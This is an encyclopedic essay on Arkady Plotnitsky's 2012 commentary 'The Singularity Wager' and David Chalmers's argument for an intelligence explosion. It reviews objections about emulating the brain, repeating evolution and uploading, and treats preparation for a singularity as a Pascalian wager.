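# Arkady Plotnitsky's "The Singularity Wager" and David Chalmers's reply

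## Chalmers's argument for a singularity and the replies to it

"The Singularity Wager: A Response to David Chalmers", by the philosopher and cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky, appeared in 2012 in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* (volume 19, issue 7–8) as one of 26 commentaries on a paper by the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers had argued that machines far more intelligent than any human will exist within centuries, unless some catastrophe or decision prevents it. Plotnitsky was not persuaded. The "wager" in his title recalls Blaise Pascal's argument that one should bet on God because of what is at stake.

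Plotnitsky is a professor at Purdue University, where he teaches in programmes on literary theory and on philosophy and literature. According to Purdue's *Featured Publication* page, he took a master's degree in mathematics in Leningrad before a doctorate in literary theory at the University of Pennsylvania. He has written at length on the philosophy of mathematics and physics, and is a nonrealist about quantum theory. *Reality without Realism* (Plotnitsky and Khrennikov 2015) sets out his "statistical Copenhagen interpretation", which rules out any description, or even conception, of what quantum objects and processes are like in themselves. This may be relevant to his dispute with Chalmers, since one of his objections concerns how closely anyone can simulate microphysical processes.

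The text of Plotnitsky's article could not be found, so this account relies on two people who had read it, Uziel Awret, who edited the symposium and wrote its introduction, and Chalmers, who replied to the commentators. Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, covers Plotnitsky's objections in one sentence. His closing paragraph also borrows Plotnitsky's remark that the debate over artificial intelligence goes back at least to Descartes and is therefore as old as modern philosophy.

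### From AI to AI++

The central idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, since that is an intellectual activity too. It could then build a machine better than itself, which could build a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the word "singularity" in 1983, and people have since used it for several things, including any technological change so fast that nobody can foresee its consequences. In *The Singularity*, the target article of the symposium, Chalmers (2010) uses the word only for Good's recursive process.

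Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", an idea he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that processor speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers are machines running on those processors. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would take four years. Chalmers says that physical limits would stop this well short of infinity. His argument does not depend on a speed explosion, because intelligence could explode without one, though the two would work well together.

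The argument uses three labels. AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers then reasons as follows:

1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
2. If there is AI, then soon afterwards, absent defeaters, there will be AI+.
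3. If there is AI+, then soon afterwards, absent defeaters, there will be AI++.
4. So before too long, absent defeaters, there will be AI++.

He calls the first step the equivalence premise, the second the extension premise and the third the amplification premise.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so "before too long" also means within centuries, though perhaps one more than "before long". Chalmers meant these spans to be cautious. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and in 1996 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had expected a singularity by 2021. Chalmers thought the hard part was software and nobody in 2010 had come close to the right algorithms. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half. The argument itself commits him only to a timescale of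 centuries, and he relies heavily on this in his reply to Plotnitsky.

A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they have to create further intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war. Others are motivational: people, or their machine successors, might decide that a singularity would be bad and stop the research. Chalmers does not define a defeater as whatever would prevent a singularity, because the conclusion would then mean little more than that superintelligence will arise unless something prevents it. Since his definition presupposes the capacity, the impossibility of copying a brain would not count as a defeater. It would instead make the premise that we will be able to copy one false. (Chalmers admits that the distinction is sometimes unclear, for instance when resources run short.) An objection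 from complexity of the kind Plotnitsky raises therefore challenges the argument itself, and the qualification "absent defeaters" does not answer it.

### Two arguments for the first premise

Chalmers offers two separate reasons to expect human-level AI, and either would do if it were sound. The emulation argument runs:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will have the capacity to emulate that machine.
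3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Emulating a brain, in this sense, means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system of law-governed parts that interact in lawful ways, which is how biology describes every other organ. He bases the second step on the claims that microphysical processes can be simulated as closely as one likes and that a close enough simulation of them will emulate any machine. He adds that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines and show no sign of reaching a limit. The third step follows if a system with roughly human patterns of behaviour counts as intelligent.

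Philosophers had disputed one or another of these steps for decades. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that humans are more sophisticated than any machine, and Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computational machine could emulate human thought. Chalmers replies that an AI need not be a classical computer, or a computer at all. If the brain exploits some exotic quantum process, as Penrose believes, engineers could try to exploit it too. John Searle and Ned Block worried instead that a perfect behavioural copy might still have no mind. Chalmers sets this aside by stipulating that "intelligence" here refers to behaviour and dispositions to behave, because machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they had minds. He takes most seriously the objection that something nonmechanical, perhaps a nonphysical mind, helps to run the brain and cannot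 be emulated. He sees little evidence for this but does not consider the matter settled.

The evolutionary argument is shorter:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution did so, then we can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Human designers have foresight and intelligence, which evolution lacked, so they should in principle be able to reach the same result much faster. Chalmers suggests adding to both premises that evolution worked "mechanically and nonmiraculously", to make clear what a critic would have to deny. He still lists several ways to resist the argument, including that evolution may have needed a history too complex for anyone ever to duplicate artificially. He had therefore anticipated one of Plotnitsky's objections two years earlier, and he had claimed only a prima facie case for this argument.

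Neither argument is a prediction about which route will lead to AI first. Besides brain emulation and artificial evolution, Chalmers mentions machine learning and programming an AI directly from scratch. He doubts only direct programming.

Chalmers supports the extension premise by arguing that AI will probably come from, or soon lead to, an "extendible" method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. He counts learning algorithms as extendible, but not brain emulation beyond a certain point. He bases the amplification premise on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Each generation can therefore surpass the last by as much as the last surpassed the one before it.

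### The symposium

Chalmers gave the argument as a plenary keynote at the conference Toward a Science of Consciousness in Tucson, Arizona, on 15 April 2010. Awret recalls that he and Chalmers agreed at an "End-of-Consciousness Party" that the talk would suit a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. The conference's *Program Outline* (2010) lists one such party two days after the talk. The issue would gather commentaries from philosophers, AI researchers, novelists, futurists and scientists, and Chalmers would respond to them. The commentaries filled two issues, both dated 2012. The contents list from the publisher, Imprint Academic, shows thirteen commentaries in the first, 19(1–2). The second, 19(7–8), contains the other thirteen, including Plotnitsky's, and Chalmers's reply.

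In 2016 the same publisher reprinted the target article and the contents of both special issues as a book, also called *The Singularity* (Awret 2016), with a preface by the journalist Bryan Appleyard. Reviewers disagreed about its value. In *AI vs IQ*, Stephen Cave, a self-described former sceptic, called the book stimulating and credited Chalmers with being the first important mainstream philosopher to take the singularity at face value. Cave was coming round to the view that the idea deserved a serious hearing. The reviewer for Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2017) dismissed most of the philosophers' chapters as word games and complained that they disputed questions which experiment will one day settle. The complaint is partly fair, but anyone deciding whether to prepare for a singularity has to consider those questions before experiment can settle them.

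The 26 articles had 28 authors. Nine were academic philosophers, among them Daniel Dennett and Nick Bostrom, and eight were AI researchers, among them Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber. The rest came from other fields, including economics, psychiatry and physics. Plotnitsky was the only one from cultural studies. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, a reply with the same main title as the target article, sorted the contributions by attitude. He counted about four as wholeheartedly in favour, meaning that they think a singularity likely: Hutter, Schmidhuber, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the physicist Frank Tipler. Another eleven or so were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical, and about seven, including Plotnitsky, were wholeheartedly sceptical. (These add up to 25 because his lists omit an article about consciousness by the philosopher Richard Brown.) The tally covers only people who accepted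 an invitation to comment or sent something in unasked, so it should not be read as a poll of expert opinion.

### How the sceptics replied

Chalmers had numbered his premises so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step they rejected. By his own account, this only partly worked. Four of the seven firm sceptics did not really engage with the steps. Three of them named something they feared AI would leave out: understanding, for the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield; embodiment, for the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen; culture, for the psychiatrist Chris Nunn. Chalmers answers that an AI could have a robot body and live among other intelligent systems, or that programmers could simulate the brain's surroundings along with the brain, though this would take more computing. He also says the argument still works if "understanding" replaces "intelligence". This last reply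 is harder to defend than it looks, because the target article had avoided Searle's and Block's objections by defining intelligence as behaviour, and the new version of the argument can't avoid them that way. It needs Chalmers's further view, which he defends elsewhere, that a system which copies our internal computational structure copies our understanding too.

The fourth, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, held that nobody could design a system more intelligent than humans without complete self-knowledge and a complete cognitive psychology. Chalmers thinks researchers could first build an emulation by brute force, then learn the theory by experimenting on it.

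The mild sceptics engaged more closely with the argument. The economist Robin Hanson found its conclusion too weak to be interesting because intelligence is already growing. He argued that IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade and culture is developing too, so superintelligence would eventually arrive without AI. Chalmers replies that three points a decade makes 90 points in 300 years, which might reach the level of AI+ but is far less than the gap between a mouse and a human. The philosopher Jesse Prinz predicted that humanity would suffer a catastrophe first, perhaps at the hands of beings who are simulating us. Chalmers can accept much of this, since he includes catastrophe in his list of defeaters.

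That leaves three wholehearted sceptics who, Chalmers says, engage his arguments in detail: Selmer Bringsjord, Drew McDermott and Plotnitsky. Bringsjord, a philosopher and logician, argued from the theory of computation. Ordinary computers can do only what a Turing machine can do, and no such machine can create one of a more powerful class, so a chain of machines that starts from ordinary AI never reaches AI++. The argument is weak because it assumes that superintelligence requires a more powerful class. If human brains are Turing-level systems, then so are those of mice and apes, and the same class includes both mice and Einstein. Bringsjord gave no reason to think that Einstein was near the upper limit of intelligence within that class.

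In *Response to The Singularity by David Chalmers*, the AI researcher McDermott (2012) challenges the amplification premise by pointing out that an endless series of improvements can still approach a limit if each is much smaller than the one before. Chalmers replies that his definitions exclude this, because they require every generation to beat its predecessor by at least a fixed amount. The reply is correct, but one can still ask whether a next generation that much better will always be possible. Chalmers allowed in the target article that returns might diminish, with a gain of 10 per cent followed by one of 5 and then one of 2.5. If that series continued for ever, the total gain would level off at a little over 20 per cent.

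Plotnitsky challenged the first premise. According to Chalmers, he suggested that the brain may be too complex to emulate before long, and that evolution may have needed more complexity than artificial evolution could reproduce in that time.

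## Plotnitsky's objections to emulating the brain and repeating evolution

Awret and Chalmers describe the first of these objections differently. According to Awret, Plotnitsky denied that anyone can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely, which contradicts one of the two claims Chalmers had used to support the second step of his emulation argument. In his reply, Chalmers answers a more practical worry, that the brain may be too complex for us to emulate before long, and does not mention the denial. Plotnitsky may well have held both views, but they need different answers, since showing that such simulation is possible would not show how long it would take to emulate a brain.

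### Simulating the brain

Neither summary gives Plotnitsky's reason for the denial, but there are two possible reasons in quantum physics. First, according to Science Questions with Surprising Answers (2014), a physics site at West Texas A&M University, someone with all the information there is about a quantum object could still calculate only what it is most likely to do. Since the universe consists of such objects, nobody could simulate it exactly. Second, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that we quite possibly can't measure and copy the state of a brain without disturbing it, the way we can with a computer's memory.

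Neither reason weakens the emulation argument much. A simulation can include chance by drawing random numbers with the probabilities that quantum theory supplies. It could then do what a given brain might have done, though it would not predict what that brain will do next. Climate models similarly produce realistic weather without correctly predicting the weather on a particular day in 2060. Copying matters for reproducing one person's brain in its exact current state, which AI does not require. (Aaronson, unlike Penrose, sees nothing particularly exotic in the biology of the brain.) If Plotnitsky's nonrealism about quantum theory was behind the objection, it would not obviously help him either, because it leaves the theory's probabilities unchanged, and the simulation uses only those.

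Chalmers had also claimed more than he needed. Arbitrarily close simulation would be enough for emulation, but he defined emulation as reproducing approximate patterns of behaviour, which only takes a close enough simulation. So one can accept Plotnitsky's denial that arbitrarily close simulation is possible and still think that we will emulate the brain. But one loses the guarantee that simulation can be close enough however fine the relevant details of the brain are, so somebody has to find out how fine they are.

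The amount of computation required raises the same question. A full quantum description of *n* particles with two states each takes, in general, 2ⁿ numbers, which for 300 particles is more than there are atoms in the observable universe. No ordinary computer will simulate a brain that way, so an emulation would have to work at a coarser level, perhaps that of neurons or large molecules. The worry about complexity is then that even the coarsest level that works may be too detailed for us to simulate.

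Chalmers answers by allowing plenty of time. He thinks it more than likely that by 2100 we will be able to simulate individual cells, their connections and their plasticity very well. He adds a century for whatever else in the structure of neurons and the overall architecture of the brain is relevant to intelligent behaviour, and another for the body and its interactions with the environment, which makes roughly three centuries in all. He calls these figures "seat-of-the-pants estimates" and admits that they are not science. He also cites a 2008 report in which Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom suggested that brain emulation might be possible within decades, though he is a little sceptical of that.

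Chalmers is right to admit this, because he assumes that a century is enough for each layer of difficulty and gives no rate of progress to check that against. But the objection, at least as he reports it, is no more precise. To defeat a premise about centuries, a critic has to give some reason to think the job needs more of them than Chalmers allows, and the brain's complexity alone is not such a reason. Greenfield came closer by naming a specific complication, that neurons adapt to new situations and so are not fixed components. Chalmers replies that we could simulate the biochemistry behind this too, and that the extra detail is a difference in degree, not in kind.

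### Repeating evolution

The objection from complexity is stronger against the evolutionary argument. Chalmers concedes that hundreds of millions of years of evolution involve much more complexity than the brain they produced. He replies that we would not need to emulate that history. We would need only a relevantly similar process, one that produces an intelligent system, perhaps by quite a different route. The objection then depends on whether intelligence can evolve only through a degree of complexity that we could not reproduce within centuries. Chalmers would be surprised if so, and he points out that artificial evolution had some strong accomplishments in its first few decades, but he says he has no knockdown argument.

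In the same symposium, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raise a separate objection that further weakens the evolutionary argument. Even if intelligence almost never evolves on suitable planets, the few beings who do evolve it will find that evolution produced them. Because of this "observer selection effect", our existence is poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily, and so poor evidence that artificial evolution would produce it.

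One way around the problem is the "self-indication assumption", on which we should favour hypotheses with more observers. Suppose there are a billion suitable planets and two hypotheses that seem equally likely beforehand: intelligence evolves on one planet in ten, or on one in a billion. The first predicts a hundred million intelligent species and the second only one. If all species have about the same population, we should favour the first by a hundred million to one. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to this. He also agrees with Shulman and Bostrom that selection effects do not undercut the evidence from the separate evolution of intelligence in animals such as octopuses.

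The octopus is less useful against Plotnitsky. It suggests that intelligence does not require extraordinary luck, but octopuses have an evolutionary history as long as ours, so they leave open whether a shorter and simpler process would be enough. In the end Chalmers gives the evolutionary argument a "secondary role" and relies mainly on the emulation argument. This is his largest concession to Plotnitsky, and he makes it partly because of observer selection.

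### Copying a person

Plotnitsky's remaining objection concerns uploading, the transfer of a person's brain processes to a computer. He suggested that nobody could copy a person exactly without, perhaps, running the whole history of the universe again. Chalmers reports no more of Plotnitsky's reasoning. Even repeating history might not produce a literally exact copy, because chance events at the quantum level could turn out differently the second time.

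Chalmers replies that uploading does not require an exact copy. The simulation has to match the essential components of a person's cognitive system, and the relations among them, to within roughly the range of background noise. The upload would then behave as the person might have behaved in a similar environment, even if not exactly as the person would have. He thinks this may take longer than decades but sees no obstacle in principle.

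This is a good reply. Brains fluctuate all the time without making anyone a different person, so differences of the same size should not disqualify a copy. But the reply works only if we can tell which fluctuations are noise, which depends on how much of the brain's fine detail matters.

### How much detail is enough

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, raised this problem for Chalmers's later book *Reality+*, where Chalmers asks readers to suppose a "perfect" simulation of a brain. Godfrey-Smith thinks the idea is ill-posed. If a simulated process takes a millisecond longer than the original, or two parallel processes are slightly less synchronised, the two systems differ slightly, and we can say only that they are functionally similar to some degree.

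Some tiny differences may also matter. Drawing on the work of Bruno van Swinderen, who studies flies, Godfrey-Smith describes a brain in which large-scale electrical oscillations make individual neurons more or less likely to fire, and the firing also affects the oscillations. A neuron contributes to the activity of different groups of neurons depending on when it fires, so treating that timing as noise would leave out part of the mechanism. Godfrey-Smith expects that gradually replacing a person's neurons with artificial ones would change the person's behaviour, at first by no more than a millisecond here or a millimetre of hand movement there. He sees no reason to assume that the person's experience would stay the same.

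In *Taking the Simulation Hypothesis Seriously*, Chalmers (2024) replied, much as he had to Plotnitsky, that the simulations he had in mind need to be humanlike, which does not require perfectly simulating any actual person. Godfrey-Smith (2024), in *Simulation Scenarios*, responded that he had never said otherwise. He was attacking passages in which Chalmers used perfect simulation as a premise to show that a mind does not depend on what it is made of. He put the probability that simulations could have roughly humanlike experience at 10 per cent.

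The exchange favours Chalmers on the 2010 argument, because that argument defines intelligence by behaviour, and people differ from one another by far more than a millisecond or a millimetre without ceasing to be intelligent. Godfrey-Smith was mostly concerned with experience, and someone could doubt that a simulated brain would feel anything but accept that it could do physics. Still, if he is right about timing, a simulation of neurons that leaves out the oscillations might not do physics either. His doubts about experience matter more for uploading, since people who upload themselves presumably hope to keep having experiences.

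In 2026 the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, turned from what is possible in principle to what is feasible. She calls a system "practically medium independent" if some formal description of it can account for its observed behaviour and engineers could feasibly implement that description in a fundamentally different material. Digital computing meets both conditions, but Chirimuuta argues that brain-based cognition does not. Processes that exploit the particular properties of their material use less energy and matter. A digital computer gives up that efficiency, so in her view brains would not have evolved to work like one. She quotes figures of about 17 watts for the brain and 2 megawatts for a large computing cluster, which is more than 100,000 times as much. She also points out that a neuron's firing ultimately releases a chemical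 at a synapse, and that chemical signalling depends on factors such as the shapes of particular proteins. She concludes that we should not expect human-like artificial general intelligence without dramatic breakthroughs in bioengineering or in new inorganic methods of computing.

The philosopher Zoe Drayson has defended the opposite view, that computation is the implementation of a formal system and so does not inherently depend on any physical property of neurons or electronics. Chirimuuta asks why we should think that the brain implements a formal system at all. Neuroscientists build computational models by leaving out physical detail, and the existence of such a model does not show that the brain was running it. Even a computation that could in principle run on anything might take too many resources to run on silicon.

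Chirimuuta's argument is a reasonable starting point for defending Plotnitsky today, because it gives a reason why the relevant detail would take a lot of resources to reproduce and makes no contentious claim about microphysics. But it is a stronger objection to near-term predictions than to Chalmers's position. She accepts that a technological breakthrough could overturn a judgement of infeasibility, and several breakthroughs could happen in three centuries. Chalmers also never insisted on silicon, so if AI requires living tissue, engineers might build it from that. Finally, Chirimuuta asks what it would take to match the brain's combination of robustness, adaptability and energy efficiency. A machine that did everything a person can do but used a thousand times the power would not match that combination, but it would still be AI by Chalmers's definition.

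### The route through machine learning

By December 2026 the most capable AI systems were products of machine learning. Companies built them by training artificial neural networks, which resemble the brain only loosely, on enormous amounts of data. They did not emulate a brain or rerun evolution. In his reply to Aleksander, Chalmers had already remarked that machine learning might take a route quite different from that of human intelligence.

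These systems write software and solve hard mathematical problems, but they still make mistakes that a careful person would not. Whether they are already AI in Chalmers's sense depends on how one weighs those abilities against those mistakes.

In 2012, a critic who refuted both the emulation argument and the evolutionary argument would have removed most of the support Chalmers had offered for his first premise. Machines now do a good deal of what the premise predicts, which gives it further support, so a critic today would also have to argue that machine learning will stall short of human level for centuries. Neither summary of Plotnitsky's article contains anything relevant to that claim.

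Plotnitsky's defenders could point out that these models learn largely from what people have written, so they depend on the results of human evolution. This is true, and it is a reason not to count the models as a success for the evolutionary argument. But it does not count against the first premise, which says only that there will be AI. Progress in machine learning does little to answer the objection about uploading a person, because training a model does not transfer anybody's brain to a computer.

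### Granting the first premise

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad lists Plotnitsky with Dreyfus, Lucas and others who doubt that machines will reach human-level intelligence any time soon. Thorstad calls their concerns well taken but controversial, since many AI researchers are optimistic about reaching human level within the century. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but argues against the growth in intelligence that is supposed to follow.

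He argues that a singularity would require a long period of accelerating growth, and that even exponential growth is often too slow. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. In one of Bostrom's models, it grows that much within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad warns against projecting such curves forward. A well-known 1960 model predicted that world population would become infinite by 2026, but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

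He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, and by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Computer hardware doubled in capacity about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but research productivity fell eighteen-fold, so maintaining that pace required enormous growth in spending and staff. The hardware example can also support Chalmers, because progress continued while the number of researchers grew, and if AI systems can do research, their number could grow very fast. Whether it would grow fast enough to offset falling productivity is an open question, and it is more useful for assessing Chalmers's argument than the question of whether anyone can copy a brain.

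The claim Thorstad argues against is also somewhat stronger than Chalmers's conclusion. A thousandfold increase over 350 years would be much too slow for the amplification premise, which allows only decades, but it is not far outside the "centuries" that Chalmers allows for superintelligence as a whole. Chalmers thought his arguments' success might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

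## Belief in the singularity as a wager

Plotnitsky's known objections concern what people will be able to build or copy, and how soon. The title of his article also suggests the question of how to act while nobody knows the answers. In the *Pensées*, Blaise Pascal asked how to act without knowing whether God exists.

### Pascal's argument

Anselm, Aquinas and Descartes had tried to prove that God exists. Pascal thought reason could not decide the matter, and argued that people should bet on God because it is the better bet. He also thought nobody can decline to bet, since putting off the choice amounts to betting against God.

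In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Pascal's Wager*, Alan Hájek finds four arguments in a single section of the *Pensées*. One is that if you bet on God, you win everything if you are right and lose nothing if you are wrong. Pascal imagines an opponent who replies that he may be wagering too much. A believer gives up some worldly pleasures, for instance, which is a real loss if God does not exist.

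Pascal's answer, which is the argument people usually mean by "Pascal's wager", depends on expected value. To find an option's expected value, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Hájek and Elizabeth Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, give the example of a coin toss that wins you $10 on heads and costs you $1 on tails. The bet is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1, or $4.50 on average, and declining it is worth nothing, so you should take it. Pascal's own bet looks like this, where *a*, *b* and *c* are finite:

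| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on God | ∞ | *a* |
| Bet against God | *b* | *c* |

If *p* is the probability that God exists, the expected values are:

- betting on God: *p* × ∞ + (1 − *p*) × *a* = ∞
- betting against God: *p* × *b* + (1 − *p*) × *c*, which is finite

Any positive fraction of infinity is still infinity, so a probability of one in a trillion works as well as one half. The argument has force for everyone except those who give God's existence a probability of zero or refuse to give it one.

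The same property of infinity is a problem for Pascal's argument. Suppose you toss a coin and bet on God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so this has the same expected value as betting on God outright. Hájek points out that even someone who ignores the question and goes out for a hamburger has some small chance of ending up a believer, so that choice has infinite expected value too. Pascal's premises therefore don't favour betting on God over any other action that might lead to belief. One repair is to make the prize finite but extremely large, because half of a finite prize is worth less than the whole.

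### What Plotnitsky may have meant

Neither Awret, in his introduction, nor Chalmers, in his reply to Plotnitsky, discusses the wager. Chalmers counts Plotnitsky among the wholehearted sceptics, so Plotnitsky may not be recommending the bet. But he could be, because Pascal addressed his wager to people whom the evidence had not convinced. Plotnitsky may have meant that people should prepare for a singularity despite their doubts. He may equally have meant that people who believe in it are gambling when they think they are reasoning.

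### An illustration

To illustrate with numbers that are not Plotnitsky's, suppose that preparing for a singularity loses 1 unit of value whether or not a singularity comes, and gains 1,000 units if one does. If the probability of a singularity is *p*, preparing has an expected value of 1,000*p* − 1, compared with 0 for doing nothing. Preparing therefore has the higher expected value when *p* is more than 1 in 1,000.

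This assumes that preparation works. If it has only a one-in-ten chance of making the difference, the gain averages 100 units and the threshold rises to 1 in 100.

Now suppose that someone can say only that the probability lies between 0 and 0.1. The expected value of preparing then lies between −1 and 99, so the calculation does not show whether to prepare. Although 99 per cent of the probability range is above the threshold, this supports preparing only if all parts of the range are equally likely, which is more than this person claims to know. A cautious person might judge each option by its lowest expected value and do nothing, while a more hopeful one might use the highest and prepare.

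Hájek has argued that Pascal's wager fails in a similar way for anyone whose range of probabilities for God includes zero. One could respond that it is dogmatic to allow a probability of zero for something that could be true. This rescues Pascal's wager because the prize is infinite, so any positive number at the bottom of the range is enough. Excluding zero isn't sufficient when the stakes are finite, since a range from 1 in 10,000 to 0.1 still gives preparing an expected value anywhere from −0.9 to 99.

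Settling the matter takes evidence about the singularity itself that justifies putting the bottom of the range above 1 in 1,000. So a finite wager can't replace Chalmers's arguments. It only lowers the standard they have to meet. Objections like Plotnitsky's still matter because they are reasons to put the bottom of the range lower.

Someone might refuse to give even a range of probabilities. On one reading of Pascal, we have no evidence about God, and naming any probability would be pretending that we had some. This is harder to say about a singularity, because people know a fair amount about brains and computers, even if they disagree about what follows from it.

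### Very large stakes and very small probabilities

Hájek and Jackson mention the philosopher Derek Leben, who argued in 2020 that the risks of pursuing AI outweigh the benefits because there is a chance of an infinite loss. This argument faces a version of a difficulty in Pascal's own wager. Giving up AI might leave humanity without the means to prevent some other catastrophe. If that loss is also infinite, both options have an expected value of minus infinity, so comparing their expected values gives no reason to prefer either.

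It seems better to treat the stakes as finite, however large. But large finite stakes can also outweigh small probabilities, as Bostrom showed with "Pascal's mugging". A mugger offers to use magic to give Pascal an extra 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life in return for his wallet. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and he thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger is telling the truth. The expected gain is 100 happy days, so it seems Pascal should hand over the wallet.

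Most people find this absurd, and a natural response is to treat very small probabilities as zero, but that has odd results too. Suppose a warlord has a medicine that could save millions of lives, and offers to release it if you give him your wallet now and it snows in Los Angeles next week. Snow is extremely unlikely there, but paying seems reasonable. Philosophers have not agreed on a rule under which we should refuse the mugger but pay the warlord. Some, such as Hayden Wilkinson, think that denying that huge stakes can outweigh tiny probabilities has worse consequences than accepting that they can.

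The computer scientist Nick Szabo warns against what he calls "Pascal's scams", movements that ask people to hope for or worry about very improbable outcomes with enormous consequences. He thinks the finite versions now do more harm than Pascal's infinite one. In the passage reposted as *Nick Szabo: Beware Pascal's Scams*, his example is a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $1 billion, which by naive reasoning would justify almost $1 million worth of effort. He worries that such odds are themselves very uncertain. This is a fair concern about the illustration above, where a small error in the probability can turn a good bet into a bad one. But 1 in 1,000 is much larger than the mugger's probability. People buy insurance against risks of that size, and insurance is sensible because there is decent evidence about the risk.

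### Rival outcomes

The best-known objection to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods. Pascal had the Catholic God in mind, but someone could make the same case for a god who rewards a different faith and punishes Catholics. Diderot wrote, "An Imam could reason just as well this way" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

A singularity raises a similar problem, because it could go well or badly. Someone who expects superintelligent machines to cure diseases may want to build them sooner, and someone who expects them to kill people may want to delay or prevent them. Both can appeal to enormous stakes. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that hastening a singularity gains 1,000 units if it goes well and loses 1,000 if it goes badly. Let *p* be the probability that it comes and *q* the probability that it goes well if it does. The expected value of hastening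 it is then

1,000*p* × (2*q* − 1).

This is positive if *q* is above one half and negative if *q* is below. A higher *p* makes the choice matter more but does not change which option is better. With *p* at 1 per cent, hastening is worth 2 units if *q* is 0.6 and −2 if *q* is 0.4. So advice to "bet on the singularity" has to specify which action counts as the bet.

The problem is less serious for the singularity wager than for Pascal's. If several gods each offer an infinite reward, the expected values tie, and Pascal's defenders have to add a rule for breaking ties, such as choosing the most probable god. The singularity wager's outcomes are finite, so people can weigh them against each other without such a rule. Researchers can also study how AI systems behave and revise their estimate of *q*. Some preparations, such as working out how to make these systems safe, are worthwhile on either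 view.

### Believing and preparing

Pascal knew that people cannot believe whatever they like, so he advised an unbeliever to act like a believer, by taking holy water and having masses said, expecting that belief would follow. Jackson distinguishes a "doxastic" wager, in which one believes in God, from an "acceptance" wager, in which one acts as if God exists or makes a religious commitment.

For a singularity, only the second kind makes much sense. God might reward people for their faith, but a country that has prepared for superintelligent machines is equally well prepared whether its officials believed the machines would come or thought the chance was 2 per cent. In the illustration, a 2 per cent chance makes preparation worth 19 units, so nobody has to believe that a singularity will happen. Believing it for the sake of the payoff could even do harm, because someone who was certain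 of a singularity would have no reason to prepare for the case in which none comes, and might spend far too much.

Preparation also comes in degrees, whereas Pascal presents a single choice about how to live. A government can pay for ten researchers or ten thousand. This weakens the analogy but makes the practical problem easier, because a person who is unsure of the probability can start with something cheap.

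### Chalmers's one per cent

In the symposium, McDermott said that environmental catastrophe and nuclear war were more important subjects than the singularity, and Dennett said the same about our dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that if there is even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people or so should be thinking hard about it now. That would still leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment.

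Chalmers's argument sounds like a wager, but it has little in common with Pascal's, because 1 per cent is not a tiny probability and a civilisation can easily spare the time of a hundred people. He was arguing that even people who doubted his arguments should want somebody to work on the subject, and the 1 per cent was not his own estimate.

He admits that all this thinking might not improve the outcome, but says we can't judge that without first doing a lot of it. That is a good reason for a first hundred people to work on the question, but it would not justify adding the next thousand, because by then the first hundred should have some idea whether the work is helping.

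In a passage from the target article that Awret quotes, Chalmers asks how we should design AI, if at all, to maximise the expected value of the outcome. He does not use expected value as a reason to believe in a singularity. Anyone who accepts his arguments for expecting one does not need a wager to justify the belief.

### The charge of fideism

In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) argue that belief in the singularity has neither rationalist support, from reasoning, nor empiricist support, from observation. They use a framework for classifying the grounds on which people believe in things that are "at once weighty and unseen", and conclude that people who believe in the singularity are fideists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes fideism as the view that faith is independent of reason or even opposed to it. The Bringsjords grant that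 people have taken fideists such as Kierkegaard seriously in religion, but add that even there, believers like Descartes, Pascal and Leibniz considered fideism little more than wishful thinking.

The charge of relying on faith is too hasty, at least against Chalmers, because relying on a bad argument is a mistake, not an act of faith. Chalmers set out his premises so that critics could attack them, and he gave the evolutionary argument a smaller role after they did. Someone relying on faith would have no reason to do either. The charge better fits people whose confidence stays the same whatever happens to the arguments, and there may well be some.

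It also depends on showing that the arguments for a singularity fail. Selmer Bringsjord, one of the two authors, tried to show this in the symposium, but his argument from the theory of computation was weak.

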